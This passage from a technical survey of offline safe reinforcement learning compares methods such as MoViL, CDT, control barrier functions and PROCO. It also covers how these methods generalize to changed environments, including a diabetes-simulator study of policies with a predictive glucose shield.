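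| GAS | The request is OOD at the start, but the policy can choose the cheap finish from the midpoint. | The request is OOD, and the log offers no way to meet it. |
| BCRL | A budget of 5 is above the lowest cost of 4, so training covers it. | The budget is lower than any in training, and the proof doesn't apply. |
| RCDT | The request is OOD, as for CDT, but the cost penalty favors the cheap start. | The penalty still favors cheap actions, but none is cheap enough. |

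The start matters for CDT because both drivers have the same initial cost label, 12, so CDT cannot use the label to choose between them. If the car starts like the second driver, its remaining target at the midpoint is −5. GAS has the same difficulty at the first step, where its training examples come only from complete episodes and every requested cost is at least 12.

Retraining CPQ for a cost limit of 5 would work on the first log if its critic combined the halves correctly. On the second log, CPQ's filter would reject every action, so training would not favor the one with the lowest cost.

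These outcomes follow from how the methods work, although none of the tests above measured them. The tests at a limit of 5 come closest, but the logs contain episodes within that limit, at least in Bullet-Safety-Gym. Chemingui and colleagues' later rerun trained an imitator on only those episodes for all eight tasks, so every task's log must include some. A simple direct test would be to delete every episode below a certain cost from a DSRL log, train each method on the rest and request a limit below that cost.

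An operator with only a log can easily find the episode with the lowest cost, but not whether combining parts of different episodes would lower it further. CAPS can give a partial warning by recording when every action fails the filter. BCRL could compare the requested limit with its estimate of the lowest possible cost before the car moves. Both checks rely on a learned cost critic. If the critic predicts a minimum cost of 4 when the true minimum is 12, both methods will accept a limit of 5, which no policy can meet.

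## Checking actions at deployment with a safe set learned from the log

CAPS checks each proposed action while the car is driving by comparing a predicted total cost with the limit. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) introduces MoViL, which instead learns the set of feasible states from the log and approves an action if it seems almost certain to keep the car in that set. Like FISOR, MoViL is designed to achieve zero violations.

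### Shrinking the safe set in rounds

MoViL starts with $\mathcal K_0$, the set of all states that carry no cost, and shrinks it in rounds:

$$\mathcal K_{k+1}=\mathcal K_k\cap\mathrm{Pre}(\mathcal K_k).$$

$\mathrm{Pre}(\mathcal K_k)$ contains the states from which at least one action is certain to lead into $\mathcal K_k$. After $k$ rounds, $\mathcal K_k$ contains the states from which some policy can avoid violations for at least $k$ more steps.

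Suppose a car approaches a wall on a small grid. At each step the driver brakes, which lowers the speed by 1, and the car moves forward by its new speed. Going past the wall is a violation. The log includes braking from every state, and the table shows which round removes each state.

| Speed | Distance 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
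| 2 | round 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 3 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 4 | round 1 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | round 2 | round 3 | kept |

Round 1 removes the six states from which the car passes the wall on its next step even if it brakes. Round 2 removes states from which braking leads to one of those six. For example, a car with speed 4 at distance 3 brakes to speed 3 and arrives at distance 0. Round 3 removes speed 4 at distance 5, because braking there leads to speed 3 at distance 2, which round 2 removed. Round 4 removes no states.

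The result depends on what the logged drivers did. If every driver with speed 3 at distance 3 held that speed instead of braking, they all reached distance 0 with speed 3. Round 2 then also removes speed 3 at distance 3, and round 3 removes speed 4 at distance 6, because braking there leads to speed 3 at distance 3. Both removed states are feasible, but the log contains no evidence of this. Removing them lowers reward but does not reduce safety.

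With continuous sensor readings, a neural network replaces the table. In each round, a logged transition is labeled 1 if it involves no violation and its next state is in the previous round's set, and 0 otherwise. The network estimates the share of transitions labeled 1 at each state, and the state stays in the set if that share is at least 10%. MoViL also keeps any logged state followed by $k$ recorded steps without a violation, whatever the network's estimate. On the benchmark tasks, training runs for 20 to 100 rounds and stops early if the set almost stops shrinking.

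### The case against discounted values

Wang and Zhang designed the rounds to avoid two problems with discounted reachability values. First, in some methods, including FISOR, a value of zero does not exactly mark the edge of the feasible set. Second, discounting shrinks the values. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a violation 500 steps away has 0.7% of its original weight, so a small network error can change the sign of the estimate. MoViL's labels are always 0 or 1, however many rounds it runs.

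They tested this on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, with a round obstacle in its way. The correct feasible set can be calculated numerically here. FVI, from the 2026 paper on reachability-preserving Bellman operators, uses discounted values whose sign is exact, but it requires a model of how the car moves.

| Method | Overlap with the correct set | Infeasible states classed as feasible | Feasible states classed as infeasible | Training time |
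|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

MoViL matches FVI without knowing the dynamics, which is impressive. But FISOR made none of the dangerous errors, and MoViL made some.

The test also provides little evidence about long horizons. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 1 and the obstacle has a radius of 0.8, so a car driving straight at the centre has to start turning about 0.7 from the obstacle's edge. If it starts slightly too late, it hits the obstacle about ten steps later. MoViL's accuracy levelled off at around ten rounds, which is consistent with this geometry. Over ten steps, a discount of 0.99 reduces a value by only about 10%. If the comparison kept FISOR's usual values of −1 and 25, FISOR's caution probably comes from its loss function, which produces an estimate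 that doesn't reach the safest logged action's value.

### The check and the fallback

MoViL checks the actions of a simple imitator, which learns from the highest-reward fifth of the episodes whose total cost is at most 10. Two other networks learn to predict whether an action taken in a given state will lead to a next state in the safe set. The score $Q_H(s,a)$ is the lower of their outputs, and the car takes the imitator's action $a_0$ if that action's score is at least 0.99.

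If the action fails, MoViL adds random noise to it to make nine alternatives. Of these ten candidates, it executes the one with the lowest predicted cost $Q_c$:

$$\pi(s)=\begin{cases}a_0&\text{if }Q_H(s,a_0)\ge0.99,\\ \arg\min_{j} Q_c(s,a_j)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

MoViL does not apply the check to the action it picks this way. Suppose $a_0$ scores 0.97, another candidate scores 0.995 with a predicted cost of 3, and a third scores 0.40 with a predicted cost of 2. The car takes the third. It can also take $a_0$, which has just failed the check. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a safety filter that would instead replace a proposed action with the closest one that keeps the next state feasible.

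The cost critic's predictions can easily conflict with the check because the critic predicts the cost of taking an action and then driving like the average logged driver. With its discount factor of 0.95, a violation 50 steps away has a weight of only 8%.

An experiment with another run-time check suggests that unchecked fallbacks contribute to violations. In *Certify, Then Select*, Moroncelli and Roveda (2026) draw several short action sequences from a trained robot policy, discard those that fail a geometric safety test and execute the remaining one with the highest predicted value. If none passes, a filter corrects one of them, but the corrected sequence may still fail the test. On a simulated assembly task with a learned model of the robot's motion, every episode with a violation had included a fallback that failed the test. The 554 episodes in which every executed sequence passed had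 no violations, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.5%.

Their results also show that a policy can run out of acceptable actions. When a forbidden zone blocked the route that a simulated vehicle had already started on, only sequences that braked passed, and the vehicle stopped short of its goal in 15% of episodes. Moroncelli and Roveda then trained a network on the controller's own logs to predict whether acceptable sequences would still be available over the next eight decisions. Choosing actions with this network raised the share of successful, violation-free episodes from 81% to 95%. MoViL's set doesn't take the policy in use into account, so it can include a state from which enough logged drivers continued safely but where none of the imitator's ten candidates matches anything those drivers did.

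### Seventeen benchmark tasks

Wang and Zhang tested MoViL on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym and nine MetaDrive tasks in DSRL, with a cost limit of 10. It met the limit on all 17 tasks, and its mean cost was 0.00 on five of them. Its highest mean cost, on CarCircle, was 0.11 times the limit, or about one cost unit per episode.

| Method | Bullet reward | Bullet normalized cost | MetaDrive reward | MetaDrive normalized cost |
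|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| FISOR | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| CDT | 0.73 | 1.41 | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| Koirala and colleagues' method | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 |

MoViL therefore beats FISOR on both reward and cost, but on eight tasks another method earned more reward while also staying within the cost limit. The largest gap is on BallRun, where MoViL earned 0.30 and CDT earned 0.88 at a normalized cost of 0.86. An operator who can tolerate a cost of 10 would prefer CDT there. On DroneCircle, MoViL did worse than FISOR on both measures, earning 0.47 at a cost of 0.05, while FISOR earned 0.60 at a cost of 0.00.

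Some of the baseline figures may come from tests with a stricter cost limit, so the comparison with older methods needs some care. CPQ's normalized cost on CarCircle is 4.48, the same figure Zheng and colleagues published for a limit of 5.

The check seems responsible for much of MoViL's safety. Without it, the imitator's average cost on the Bullet tasks was close to the limit, though its reward was higher. A version that always used the fallback, taking the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, was safer than the plain imitator but had a higher cost and a much lower reward than full MoViL. The fallback therefore works poorly on its own, and a stricter check is not always safer because it uses the fallback more often. This may be why costs rose when Wang and Zhang removed the protection for states that followed safe steps in the log. On DroneCircle, raising the threshold from 10% to 20%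 lowered the cost, but raising it to 30% increased the cost again.

### The conditions in Theorem 2

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the learned set is correct. Let $\mathcal C$ be a set of cost-free states in which the logged drivers always had a probability of at least $\alpha$ of staying in $\mathcal C$ without a violation. Suppose that transitions are deterministic, and that the classifier overestimates the share of positive labels by at most $\varepsilon_+$ and underestimates it by at most $\varepsilon_-$. With the threshold $p_{\min}$, which is 0.1 in the experiments, the theorem states that

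$$\varepsilon_+<p_{\min}\le\alpha-\varepsilon_-\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathcal C\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal K}_k\subseteq\mathcal K_k .$$

The learned set $\widehat{\mathcal K}_k$ then includes all of $\mathcal C$ and no state from which a violation within $k$ steps is unavoidable.

The condition on $\alpha$ requires the log to contain enough safe continuations. If the classifier underestimates by up to 0.05, at least 15% of drivers in every state of $\mathcal C$ must have continued safely. This is hard to meet at the edge of the feasible set, where only the sharpest possible turn avoids the obstacle. The log in the steering test meets it easily because it was built to include many turns at full lock. Ordinary drivers rarely turn that hard, so their log would produce a smaller set and make the car more cautious without making it more dangerous.

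The bound on classifier error matters more for safety. It must hold at every state still in the set, including states that no driver visited, and an operator cannot use data from the same log to verify it at those unvisited states.

Random outcomes break the guarantee in a different way. Suppose 15% of logged cars got through a slippery bend by luck and the rest crashed, whatever the driver did. The share of positive labels, 0.15, is above the threshold, so the bend stays in the safe set. Any action that leads into the bend then gets the label 1 and passes a well-trained check. Once the car is in the bend, every action scores about 0.15 and fails the check, but by then no action can lower the 85% chance of a crash.

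The 0.99 threshold for actions also lets risk accumulate over an episode. If every action in a 300-step episode had a 1% chance of taking the car out of the safe set, each would pass the check, but the car would leave the set in about 95% of episodes.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem covers only the sets. It does not bound the errors of $Q_H$, which is used to approve actions, or cover the fallback.

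### Scores in states that the log never contained

The check still returns a score between 0 and 1 in an unlogged state. Both of its networks learn only from logged transitions, and nothing in the training lowers their scores outside the log. FISOR chooses among sampled actions using a hazard critic with the same limitation.

Even a threshold of 0.99 offers little protection here, because the networks can produce scores very close to 0 or 1 far from their data. MoViL uses ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. Far enough from the data in any direction, the network's output before conversion to a probability changes linearly with distance, so the score usually approaches 0 or 1.

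Suppose the fastest logged drivers were also the most skilled, so higher speeds went with safer outcomes. At 10 m/s, the fastest speed in the log, the network's raw value for holding course is 3, which gives a score of 0.95, and the action fails the check. If the raw value rises by 1 for each additional metre per second, the score at 12 m/s is 0.993 and the action passes, although no logged driver took the bend at that speed. Using the lower of two networks' scores helps only if the networks disagree, and both learned the same pattern from the same drivers. The imitator and the cost critic also learned from those drivers, so all of MoViL's parts can fail in the same state.

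How often this happens is unknown. MoViL has no detector for OOD states, and Wang and Zhang tested it only in the environments that produced the logs. Training the safe set and the check on a quarter of the data barely changed the results on three tasks. This suggests that MoViL can work with less data on those tasks, but it doesn't test unfamiliar states, because a random quarter of a log generally covers the same kinds of states as the whole.

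### Barrier functions that are cautious away from the log

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, build this caution into training. A control barrier function $B(x)$ gives each state $x$ a score that is at least zero in the safe set and negative outside it. In every state of the region it covers, at least one action $u$ must satisfy a condition such as

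$$\dot B(x,u)+\eta\,B(x)\ge0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which the score changes under that action and $\eta$ is a positive constant. The car may approach the edge of the safe set, but only more and more slowly. Suppose $B$ is the distance to a wall in metres, the driver sets the speed directly, and $\eta$ is 0.5 per second. The highest permitted speed is 5 m/s at a distance of 10 m and 1 m/s at 2 m. If the policy asks for 3 m/s at 2 m, the filter changes it to 1 m/s, the closest action that satisfies the condition.

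Tabbara and Sibai train a network as the barrier, using logged states labeled safe or unsafe and a learned model of the dynamics. At each safe logged state, they sample random actions, use the model to predict the states these would lead to, and lower the barrier's score at those states. This makes the barrier rate states just off the logged paths as less safe than those on them. However, the sampled actions reach only one step beyond the log, and the model has to extrapolate to predict where unlogged actions lead. Further away, the score again depends on how the network extrapolates.

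| Test | No filter | Learned barrier without the extra caution | Conservative barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation from camera images, imitation policy: episodes with a collision | 36% | 6% | 0% |
| Swimmer: average normalized cost of five policies | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 |
| Hopper: average normalized cost of five policies | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

The extra caution clearly helped on these tasks, although with zero collisions in 50 runs, the true rate could still be almost 6%. In a simpler navigation task, both barriers prevented every collision. One policy, BCQ-Lag, still exceeded its limit on Swimmer and Hopper even with the conservative barrier. Tabbara and Sibai picked the best settings and training checkpoints for each barrier, presumably by running them in the simulator.

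On Swimmer, policies filtered by the barrier without the extra caution were less safe than unfiltered ones. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that distribution shift may be the reason. A filter changes the policy's actions, so it can take the robot to states that neither the drivers nor the unfiltered policy would have reached, where the filter's scores may be wrong.

Too much caution can raise the cost. Labelling every state reached by a sampled action as unsafe raised the average cost on Swimmer to between 6.6 and 6.9, depending on network size. Many of those states lie right beside safe logged ones, so the network had to learn contradictory labels. The paper gives no formal guarantee for the method.

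In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) compared the conservative barrier with FISOR on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle. With the conservative barrier, 93.6% of episodes were safe, compared with 95.8% for FISOR. Their own barrier, which learns only from logged transitions and uses a dynamics model only to choose actions, reached 98.3%. When they also used the learned model to train the barrier, the figure fell to 94.6%, which suggests that errors in model-generated transitions affect the safe set. They stress that their learned barrier is not a formally verified certificate.

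### Logs with no violations

All these checks need to learn which states are dangerous. If a log has no violations, MoViL labels every transition 1 in the first round and therefore in every later round, so no state ever leaves the set. A network trained only on these positive labels approves everything. The conservative barrier would still give lower scores to states off the logged paths, but its scores would not show which of those states are dangerous.

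PROCO, the method in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, generates the violations missing from the log. It uses a learned model of the environment and a program, written by a language model, that flags unsafe states and near misses. In one task, the language model received an explanation of the sensor readings and the rule that a robot must stay at least 0.3 m from hazards and not touch pillars.

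The program should catch the 100 real violations kept for testing and flag 10% to 30% of the safe states in the log. The language model's first program flagged states within 0.3 m of a hazard or 0.45 m of a pillar, which covered only 2% of the safe states. After feedback, the model increased the distances to 0.6 m and 0.75 m, and the program flagged 40%. The third version used 0.45 m and 0.6 m and was acceptable.

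The wide margin compensates for errors in the learned model of the environment. A robot that can no longer avoid a hazard may be several steps from touching it but only one step from the flagged zone. PROCO can therefore start at a logged state, simulate a single noisy step and keep the resulting state if it is flagged. Longer simulations let the model's errors accumulate. With five steps instead of one, the average normalized cost of FISOR with PROCO rose from 0.60 to 4.41 across 17 tasks. Almost all of the increase came from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn.

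| Version of FISOR with PROCO | Average normalized cost |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.60 |
| No imaginary steps, only new labels for the log | 1.27 |
| No testing of the program against data | 1.45 |
| No request to flag near misses | 1.51 |

The 1.45 figure is the most relevant for an operator with no recorded violations, who could not run the test on 100 real violations. It is probably somewhat pessimistic, since that operator could still check what share of the safe log the program flags. It is still far below FISOR's 10.70 without PROCO.

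The generated violations helped CPQ and COptiDICE much less. CPQ's average normalized cost fell from 17.58 to 4.33, and it met the limit on four of the 17 tasks instead of one. COptiDICE's fell from 3.37 to 2.95, and it still met the limit on only one task.

PROCO can express a danger only in terms of what the sensors record. In one walking task, the robot must stay below a speed limit, but its sensors report speed only at the end of each step. The first program missed 2 of the 100 real violations, and the language model had to set the program's threshold 15% below the true limit to allow for this. A rule about wet floors would be harder to write if no sensor reported friction, because the program would have no measurement to test.

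## New patients and altered environments: tests where the states themselves change

Nearly all the results for offline safe methods come from the environment that produced the log. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv found no tests of CPQ, COptiDICE, FISOR or CDT with changed physics, perturbed parameters, sensor noise, unseen maps or DSRL's maps. The searches did not cover altered starting states or work published only elsewhere, so such tests may exist.

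The closest evidence comes from two small tests of other offline methods, some driving studies, and a large study of simulated diabetes patients in which the policies learned online.

### Noisy controls and unfamiliar roads

Tayal and colleagues tested their offline method, EpiFlow, under imprecise control by adding random noise to each action in a boat task and two robot tasks with speed limits. The noise had a standard deviation of 5%, 10% or 20% of the largest allowed action, and they ran each setting for 100 episodes. Costs rose only mildly, and reward fell substantially only at the highest noise levels. The paper compares EpiFlow with CPQ, COptiDICE and FISOR in the ordinary tests, but reports the noise test for EpiFlow alone.

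This noise averages to zero, so the errors partly cancel. Over 20 steps of braking, independent errors of 20% leave the average braking force off by about 4.5%. Ice weakens the brakes at every step, so its effect does not cancel.

Koirala and colleagues trained one agent on easy roads with sparse traffic and another on hard roads with dense traffic, then ran both in other settings without retraining. The easy roads consist of a straight, a curve and another straight. The hard roads have a T-junction, an exit ramp and a roundabout, with twice the traffic density. Both agents stayed within the cost limits, and the agent trained on hard roads earned more reward on easier roads with sparser traffic than on the roads it was trained on. The result is encouraging, although each average covers only 20 episodes and the simulator's physics stayed the same.

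Total cost can mislead in such tests. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, a 2026 paper on attacks that alter a robot's sensor readings, points out that an attack can lower the total cost by ending the episode early. A car that violates the safety condition on 10% of 300 steps has a cost of 30. A car that violates it on half its steps but crashes after 20 steps has a cost of 10. Only the second car would meet a limit of 10, despite driving far more dangerously.

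Sensor errors are a particular concern for policies that use their whole cost limit. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) shows that the optimal solutions of safe reinforcement learning problems are vulnerable to deliberately altered observations. One likely reason is that the highest reward often lies at the limit. For example, if a car earns the most reward by passing a hazard at the minimum allowed distance of 0.30 m, a sensor that overstates the distance by 0.05 m will lead it to pass at 0.25 m and violate the constraint.

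### Which roads the DSRL tests use

DSRL's driving tests vary the traffic and the map layout, but each task builds its roads from a fixed sequence of three blocks. So a policy trained on the easy logs is never tested on a roundabout.

It is unclear whether the test episodes also reuse the exact maps in the logs. Koirala and colleagues list each task's blocks, traffic density and lanes, but not the random seeds or the number of maps. MetaDrive, the driving simulator, uses both to choose a scenario: it divides the seed by the number of available scenarios and takes the remainder. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) describes how this caused a test meant for new roads to reuse training roads. With the default of 100 scenarios, seeds 10,000 to 10,019 selected scenarios 0 to 19, which were all in the training set. The fix was to raise the number of scenarios to 10,000.

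Reusing maps could hide poor generalization. In *MetaDrive* (2021), the paper that introduced the simulator, methods trained on only a few maps had high costs on unseen maps even when their training costs were low.

The effect of a new environment also depends on the direction of the change. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) moved driving agents between two collections of recorded roads, NuPlan and the more diverse Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Agents trained on NuPlan left the road more often on the Waymo roads than agents trained on Waymo did. Agents trained on Waymo left the road less often on NuPlan than agents trained on NuPlan did, although their reward generally fell. The paper suggests that diverse training data helps, which would also fit the success of Koirala and colleagues' agent trained on the hard roads.

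### Patients who look alike to the policy

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements, from a simulator of diabetes treatment. The simulator covers type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes no insulin, and type 2, in which it makes some but responds weakly to it. The patients form three groups, type 1 with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one.

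Every five minutes, a policy recommends an insulin dose and an amount of carbohydrate. It receives 14 measurements, including the glucose reading, its trend, the insulin still active in the body and the time until the next meal. The simulator has 30 virtual patients, ten each of children, adolescents and adults. They differ in sensitivity to insulin and in how quickly they absorb and clear it, but the policy doesn't receive any of this information.

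Two patients could have the same glucose level of 130 mg/dL and match on every other measurement, yet the same dose could lower one to 85 and the other to 65, which is below the safe minimum of 70. The policy cannot distinguish them, just as FISOR's car cannot distinguish ice from a dry road, so it has to treat them alike. The simulator already blocks some mistakes, such as giving insulin when glucose is below 70 or repeating a dose too soon, so any failures occur despite these safeguards.

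Kwon and colleagues tested eight safe-learning algorithms on every combination of three diabetes types and three age groups, for a total of 72 settings. In each setting, they trained a policy on a single patient for 5 million steps, or about 48 years of simulated treatment. They then tested it without retraining on the nine other patients in the age group for seven simulated days.

### From one patient to nine others

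The first measure, time in range, is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The second is a risk index, the average over time of

$$r=10\,f(G)^2,\qquad f(G)=1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\big),$$

where $G$ is the glucose level. The risk is almost zero at 112 mg/dL and about 8 at either end of the safe range. It rises to about 18 at 54, the threshold for severely low glucose.

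| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | New patients | Change (points) | Risk, training patients | New patients | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 | +1.6 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 | +2.6 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 | +2.8 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 | +2.0 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 | +2.2 |
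| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | +1.7 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 | +1.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 | −0.4 |

Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk below 5 as the safety targets. On their training patients, seven of the eight algorithms meet both targets on average, but none of them meets either on new patients. For CPO, the time outside the safe range rises from about 3 hours a day to 5.6. PCPO improves slightly on new patients, but it does badly even on its training patients, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well it handles new ones.

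For the seven working algorithms, low glucose was more common than high glucose among the type 1 patients. With CPO, the rates were 12.4% for low glucose and 0.3% for high glucose. Time in range counts both equally, even though low glucose is the more urgent danger.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The paper's separate results for the three diabetes types average to slightly higher scores on new patients, which would make the falls about 5 to 12 points. The longer test episodes probably don't explain the fall, because the appendix describes seven-day runs for the training patients too. However, the study didn't train any policies on the other nine patients, so it can't rule out that the training patients are easier to treat. If they are, part of the fall is due to that difference rather than to the new patients being unfamiliar.

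The table also doesn't show how often the policies exceeded their cost limit. During training, each algorithm limited a specially designed cost to 100, but the published gap uses the two clinical measures.

### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a run-time check, which they call a predictive shield. It takes the insulin doses that the policy favors most and pairs each with every available amount of carbohydrate. For each pair, a learned model forecasts glucose over the next two hours. The shield flags the pair if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold set below 180, then adjusts the policy's probabilities:

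$$\pi_{\text{shield}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{M(s,a)} .$$

$M$ is −5, −10 or −15 for a flagged action, depending on the algorithm, and 0 for an action that no rule affects. If current glucose is below 60, the shield favors rescue carbohydrates and penalizes insulin, regardless of the forecast. Between 60 and 80, it switches off the forecasts because small forecast errors in that range led to repeated unnecessary corrections.

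The penalty makes a dangerous action less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 99% and a safe one 1%. A penalty of −5 lowers the probability of the dangerous dose only to 40%, while a penalty of −10 lowers it to less than 0.5%. This helps explain why the shield did little for PCPO, whose policies were poor to begin with.

The table shows how many percentage points the shield added to time in range.

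| Algorithm | Type 1, pump | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The 13–14% gains that the paper highlights for strong algorithms come from CPO and PPO-Lag in type 2 patients with pumps. Most of the other gains are much smaller. The shield still clearly helps, since 14 of the 24 combinations in the table meet both safety targets with it, compared with two without it.

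A simpler shield with fixed rules worsened glucose control in most cases. For type 1 patients treated by CPO, it cut the rate of low glucose from 12.4% to 1.8% but raised the rate of high glucose from 0.3% to 7.1%, and the risk index rose from 4.8 to 6.0. The predictive shield reduced low glucose less, to 5.5%, but it also lowered high glucose to 0.2% and the risk index to 3.2.

In another test, patients followed only some of the recommendations. With the shield, CPO's time in range averaged 83.4% across the three diabetes types with full compliance and 80.8% when patients accepted half of the recommendations. Even with full compliance, the shield added only about 3.5 points, less than half the average gain in the table, so its benefit seems to vary considerably between sets of runs.

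### Forecasts for unfamiliar patients

The shield can help with hidden differences because its forecasting model uses the patient's recent history, whereas the policy sees only the current 14 measurements. The model learns several typical patterns of glucose change and combines them with weights $w$ that fit the patient's own data:

$$w^*=\arg\min_w\;\|Gw-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2 .$$

$G$ contains the changes that each pattern predicts for past periods, $y$ contains the changes that occurred, and $\lambda$ discourages extreme weights. The model can therefore adapt to a new patient without retraining, though it needs some of that patient's data first.

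This adaptation reduced the average forecast error on the unseen test set by only 1% to 10%, depending on the group. For children with type 1 diabetes, the error fell from 31.1 to 30.0 mg/dL.

| Average forecast error after adaptation (mg/dL) | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Type 2, pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2, no pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

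The shield's safety margin is 10 mg/dL, the gap between its threshold of 80 and the safe minimum of 70. Kwon and colleagues chose it as roughly twice the model's typical error in their main forecasting test, where the average error was 2.8 mg/dL. In five of the nine groups above, the average error exceeds the margin. If the forecast for a child with type 1 diabetes is 30 mg/dL too high, the shield allows a dose with a predicted minimum of 85 even though the true minimum is 55.

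Kwon and colleagues do not make clear which patients supplied the model's training data. If the nine test patients were among them, those patients were new to the policies but not to the shield.

The paper also offers a safety theorem, which assumes that, for any action, the model overestimates glucose by more than 10 at some point in the forecast with probability at most $\alpha$. It concludes that any action the shield permits keeps glucose at 70 or above with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The large errors in several groups make the assumption doubtful for small $\alpha$, and the conclusion doesn't quite follow from it.

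The proof limits the share of proposed actions that are both permitted and dangerous. It does not limit the share of permitted actions that are dangerous, which can be much larger when the policy proposes mostly bad doses. Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 doses for a very sensitive patient, and every one would take glucose below 70. With $\alpha=5\%$, the model may overestimate glucose enough to permit 50 of them. This is within the 5% limit, but all 50 permitted doses are dangerous.

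Kwon and colleagues also acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress can invalidate the forecasts, and that the shield still needs testing with real patients.

### What this implies for policies trained from logs

These results show that a policy can meet its safety targets in actual runs on one patient and miss them on others, so an accurate cost estimate for the training patient would not be enough to ensure that an offline policy is safe for new patients. However, all eight algorithms learned by interacting with the simulator, so the results do not measure how CPQ or FISOR would perform on new patients.

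The fall could be larger or smaller for an offline policy. Like training on one patient, a log from one patient doesn't show how patients differ, and estimating cost from the log adds errors. A log from many patients might cover those differences better than training on one patient did. An offline method that avoids unlogged actions could prevent an unusually large dose, but it could also prevent the unusual dose that a new patient needs. Since the simulator is public, researchers could find out by recording logs from the training patients, training offline methods on those logs and testing the policies on the other nine patients.

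The forecasting model is the part of the study closest to offline learning, because it learned from a fixed set of records. For each age group, Kwon and colleagues collected records of 15 days of treatment by a CPO policy. If another algorithm proposes a dose that CPO rarely gave, that dose is OOD for the model, so its forecast is an extrapolation.

Logs from several environments can help a program avoid violations in a new one if it is allowed to adapt. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) used examples of safe and unsafe behaviour from a range of simulated environments to train a program to estimate the risk of a violation. The program then adapted its estimates to a new environment with unfamiliar dynamics. Across five simulated domains, this cut violations by up to half. But adapting requires data from the new environment, which an offline policy doesn't have when it is first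 deployed there.

### Falling reward and rising cost

Researchers have tested offline methods without cost limits under changed conditions more often than methods with them. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which deliberately chosen disturbances to actions harmed offline policies more than online ones. It attributes this to offline methods suppressing OOD actions. A disturbance can force such an action on the robot, and the policy may have learned little about what to do next.

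Changed physics can have a similar effect. In a simulated moon landing, *DR-SAC* (2025) altered engine power by 20%. The paper's own method, designed for uncertain dynamics, still averaged a reward of 240, while every other method fell below 180.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of changes, with 273 combinations of disturbances to observations, actions, dynamics and other parts of a task. Methods designed for robustness did better on average than standard ones, but both did markedly worse as the changes grew. The type of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well.

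These findings suggest that offline policies are fragile, but a policy's reward can fall without its cost rising, and vice versa. On a wet floor, a car that stops moving loses its reward but incurs no cost, while a car that slides through a hazard to its goal may keep its reward and exceed its cost limit. RobustRLlib can measure both reward and cost, but its two robust safe methods, RAMU and SPiDR, learn online.
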